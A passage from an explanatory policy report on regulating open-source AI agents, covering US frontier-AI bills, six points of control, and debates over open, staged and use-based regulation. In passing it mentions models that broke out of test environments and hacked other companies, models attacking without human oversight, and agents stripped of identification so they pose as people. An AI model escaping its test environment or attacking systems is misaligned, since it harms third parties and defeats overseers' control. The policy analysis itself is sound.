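| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

The bill would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. Licensed outside organisations would also assess the largest developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, says the bill covers only a handful of companies and not startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

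Someone who only writes a harness is not a frontier developer, because they train no model. A small team that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model is a less clear case. Its model might pass the threshold because the count includes the original training, but the team would not spend enough to have a large developer's duties.

The bill covers risks that arise when a model becomes part of an agent. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. One example is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model usually needs a harness to do that, but the bill requires the model's developer to assess the risk.

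An exclusion covers harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. It would probably cover an attack through a flaw in OpenClaw's Gateway, but it would be much less likely to cover a break-in that a model used OpenClaw to plan and carry out.

The bill also excludes information already available from a public source, but another foundation model doesn't count as such a source. A developer therefore couldn't claim this exclusion by showing that a free model already gives the same answer. The rule about weapons is less clear, because it covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and help from a downloadable model arguably is publicly available.

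Under the bill, publishing a model's weights could count as a substantial modification that calls for a new risk assessment. Officials can raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, more of those models will fall outside the law.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer reported that the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

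Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer. Schiff's earlier *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Approval before release would matter greatly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them afterwards.

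Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The act would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier labs, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Transformer reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

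That liability would be the most relevant part for agents. If a closed model running in OpenClaw broke into someone's website, the victim might have a claim against the model's developer. The developer could reply that the harness had given the model a bad instruction or removed a safeguard. The law would need a way to divide responsibility between the developer and the people who wrote the harness, especially when those people are volunteers.

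### Six points where control could be applied

Laws about models and commercial products are only some of the ways to control open-source agents. An agent also needs somewhere to run, and it often needs skills, access to websites or money. The table compares six points where companies or governments could apply control.

| Point of control | Whom it reaches | What it misses with a free harness and an open-weight model | Cost to lawful users |
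|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | developers of models | copies that people have already downloaded | fewer models to study or run privately |
| API access | customers of model providers | anyone running a model themselves | identity checks and wrongly refused requests |
| Hosting | people who rent servers | agents on private computers | less privacy and higher costs |
| Skill stores | publishers and users of the store | skills shared elsewhere or written by the attacker | delays and false alarms |
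| Agent identification | agents that identify themselves | agents that pose as people | registration and tracking |
| Websites and payments | agents that need an account or money | attacks that need neither | blocked agents and extra checks on people |

#### Model release and API access

Model release is the only one of these points where a government can act before an open-weight model becomes freely available. The government could require tests and delay or forbid publication if they showed the model was too dangerous. This would be most useful for a model well ahead of those already public, since withholding one that only matches them would reduce risk very little.

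A single country can control only part of the supply of open-weight models. The best ones are Chinese, so unless other governments adopted similar rules, a US rule on publication would mainly restrict American developers and might make Americans depend even more on foreign models.

API providers can respond to misuse after release, as Anthropic did when it closed the accounts of attackers using Claude Code. But a banned customer can switch to the best open-weight model, so the ban deprives them only of the closed model's lead, which is about several months.

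#### Hosting

Hosting companies have some influence over open-weight models, even though people can download them. A small model fits on a good home computer, but a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so most people would have to rent servers to run it.

A government could require hosting companies to check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to run the strongest open-weight models, and to investigate credible reports of attacks. These rules would reach many users of those models without affecting people who run small models locally. They would miss well-funded groups with their own hardware and criminals who break into other people's servers.

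The checks would be more intrusive if hosts had to inspect what an agent was doing. Many people choose open-source agents for privacy, and businesses use them with confidential files. A rule that required hosts to identify customers, but not to routinely read their data, would preserve more privacy but detect less misuse.

#### Skill stores

Skill stores mainly protect honest users from attackers. They can scan new skills, remove malicious ones and warn people who installed them, though scanners like ClawHub's also flag harmless skills.

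A store has almost no control over a user who intends harm, because they can write a skill or copy one from another site. Stricter reviews would still be worthwhile if the theft they prevented outweighed the delay for honest authors. A store could limit that delay by focusing its reviews on skills that ask for passwords or permission to run commands.

#### Agent identification

An agent could identify itself with a digital signature. Its operator creates a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request to a website with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check who sent it. If the agent misbehaves, the website can block that key or complain to the operator.

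This system proves who an agent belongs to only when the agent takes part. Someone with an open-source harness can remove the signing code and make the agent look like an ordinary browser. The website then has to guess which unsigned visitors are people.

Even a fairly accurate detector can block more people than agents. Suppose a site receives a million visits, 1% of them from unidentified agents. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people would block 9,000 visits by agents and 19,800 by people. The site could ask flagged visitors to complete a test instead of blocking them, but most of those tested would still be people.

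Identification could still help well-behaved open-source agents. A shop that now blocks all automated visitors might admit those with a known operator. For this to be fair, individuals would need a way to register a key cheaply, without going through a large AI company.

#### Websites and payment systems

Websites and payment companies can restrict an agent regardless of its code or model, because they control something the agent needs. A shop can require a person to confirm an order, and a bank can limit what an agent spends. In the earlier example, a payment card capped at $50 would have limited the loss from the gift card to $50, even though the attack on the agent had worked.

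Such limits are probably the best protection against expensive mistakes. They would do little to stop an agent from searching for weak firewalls, because the search requires no payment or permission from the target. Owners of exposed systems have to fix the flaws themselves.

These companies could also use security as a reason to exclude competitors. A shop might admit only agents from companies that pay it, or a platform might favour its own agents. This would mainly harm users of independent agents, even if those agents behaved safely.

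### Open release by default

People who favour open release think developers should be free to publish code and models unless there is a strong reason against it. Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models should be safer because many people can examine them. Meta has since built Muse on a closed model, so its practice is now more mixed. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition that open source contributes to research, innovation and economic growth, but warns that the exemptions are not "blank cheques".

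The same disagreement arose when the EU negotiated the AI Act. Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024) recounts that supporters of an open-source exemption feared regulation would discourage people from sharing knowledge, while others worried about the security effects of spreading models without restriction.

The main objection, set out by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), is that some future models could be so dangerous that the risks of publishing them would outweigh the benefits. The paper also argues that developers could pursue many of the same benefits in other ways. Publication is also irreversible, so developers can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the model.

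This objection is much stronger for models than for general harnesses, which skilled attackers can write for themselves. A ban on publishing these harnesses would mainly hurt ordinary users, who would lose software they can inspect and change.

### Staged release by capability

Under staged release, a developer widens access as it learns more about a model's risks. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February 2019 and the largest that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A developer today might first give a model to outside testers, then offer it through an API, and publish the weights only if the earlier stages went well.

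Supporters of this approach argue that each stage provides evidence while the developer can still change course. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, says companies building the most powerful systems should show they have "done their homework" before those systems are widely used. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law and lets licensed assessors adapt as models change.

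Critics think companies can exaggerate dangers and make independent research harder. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, objected on these grounds when OpenAI held back GPT-2. Little misuse followed, which might mean the caution was unnecessary or that it worked.

Staged release also depends on measuring what a model can do. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to capability, and testing the model alone may miss what it can do in a good harness. Testers should therefore run models as agents, with several harnesses and enough time for long tasks. They would also need to update the results regularly, since a new harness can make a published model more capable without changing its weights.

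### Regulating uses instead of code

A third position is that the law should focus on what people do with AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email could be marketing or fraud, depending on who receives it and what it links to. They favour putting more of the defences where attacks happen, such as in email filters.

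This approach suits general harnesses well. The same OpenClaw installation can sort invoices or send fraudulent ones, and fraud law already prohibits only the second. The AI Act partly follows this approach, because its high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose. The broader US package that included the FRONTIER Act would have limited state laws on how companies build models but left state rules on use in place, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

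Use-based rules work poorly when nobody can find the user or when the damage is too large to repair. For example, a fine after a major attack on a hospital does not help its patients. Use-based rules also don't cover harm that occurs before a company has any customers. Jacobs makes this point, citing models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Her proposal regulates the developer because the developer was running the model.

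Rules on use and rules on the most capable models can therefore cover different dangers. Users need consumer protection when a personal agent books the wrong flight, while a model that can attack infrastructure on its own may need testing before release.

### Required interoperability

The other three positions are mostly about preventing harm. Supporters of interoperability are more concerned that a few companies could control access to agents even if good free versions exist. FitzGerald argues that an agent that knows someone's habits gets harder to leave with each day, because that person would have to teach a replacement everything and reconnect each account.

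FitzGerald also worries that companies will favour their own products. A search engine shows a page of alternatives, but an agent may give a single recommendation without explaining it. The EU fined Google €2.4 billion for placing rival shopping services below its own in search results, and he thinks agents could do the same less visibly.

At a minimum, he wants users to be able to export their memories, chat histories and uploaded files in standard, human-readable formats. He also wants regulators to require the largest platforms to give outside agents meaningful access. OpenClaw's readable memory files show that at least the export demand is technically feasible.

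Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar and Boris Cherny objected to outside harnesses because of bugs and heavy use. These are weak arguments against interoperability through an API that charges per token, but better arguments against forcing a company to offer its flat-rate subscription to every program.

FitzGerald concedes that dividing an agent among several suppliers leaves users with more of the work. Security is a more serious difficulty. A company that must admit outside agents to its messaging service needs a way to stop malicious ones. It could require every agent, including its own, to have a signed identity and limited permissions. A regulator would then have to check that the company was refusing agents for genuine security reasons.

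Exporting data is easier to require because the user decides when it happens and where the file goes. But the file may contain years of private messages and guesses about the person's health or finances. A good export rule would let users leave some of this out and require the company to confirm who is asking before handing it over.
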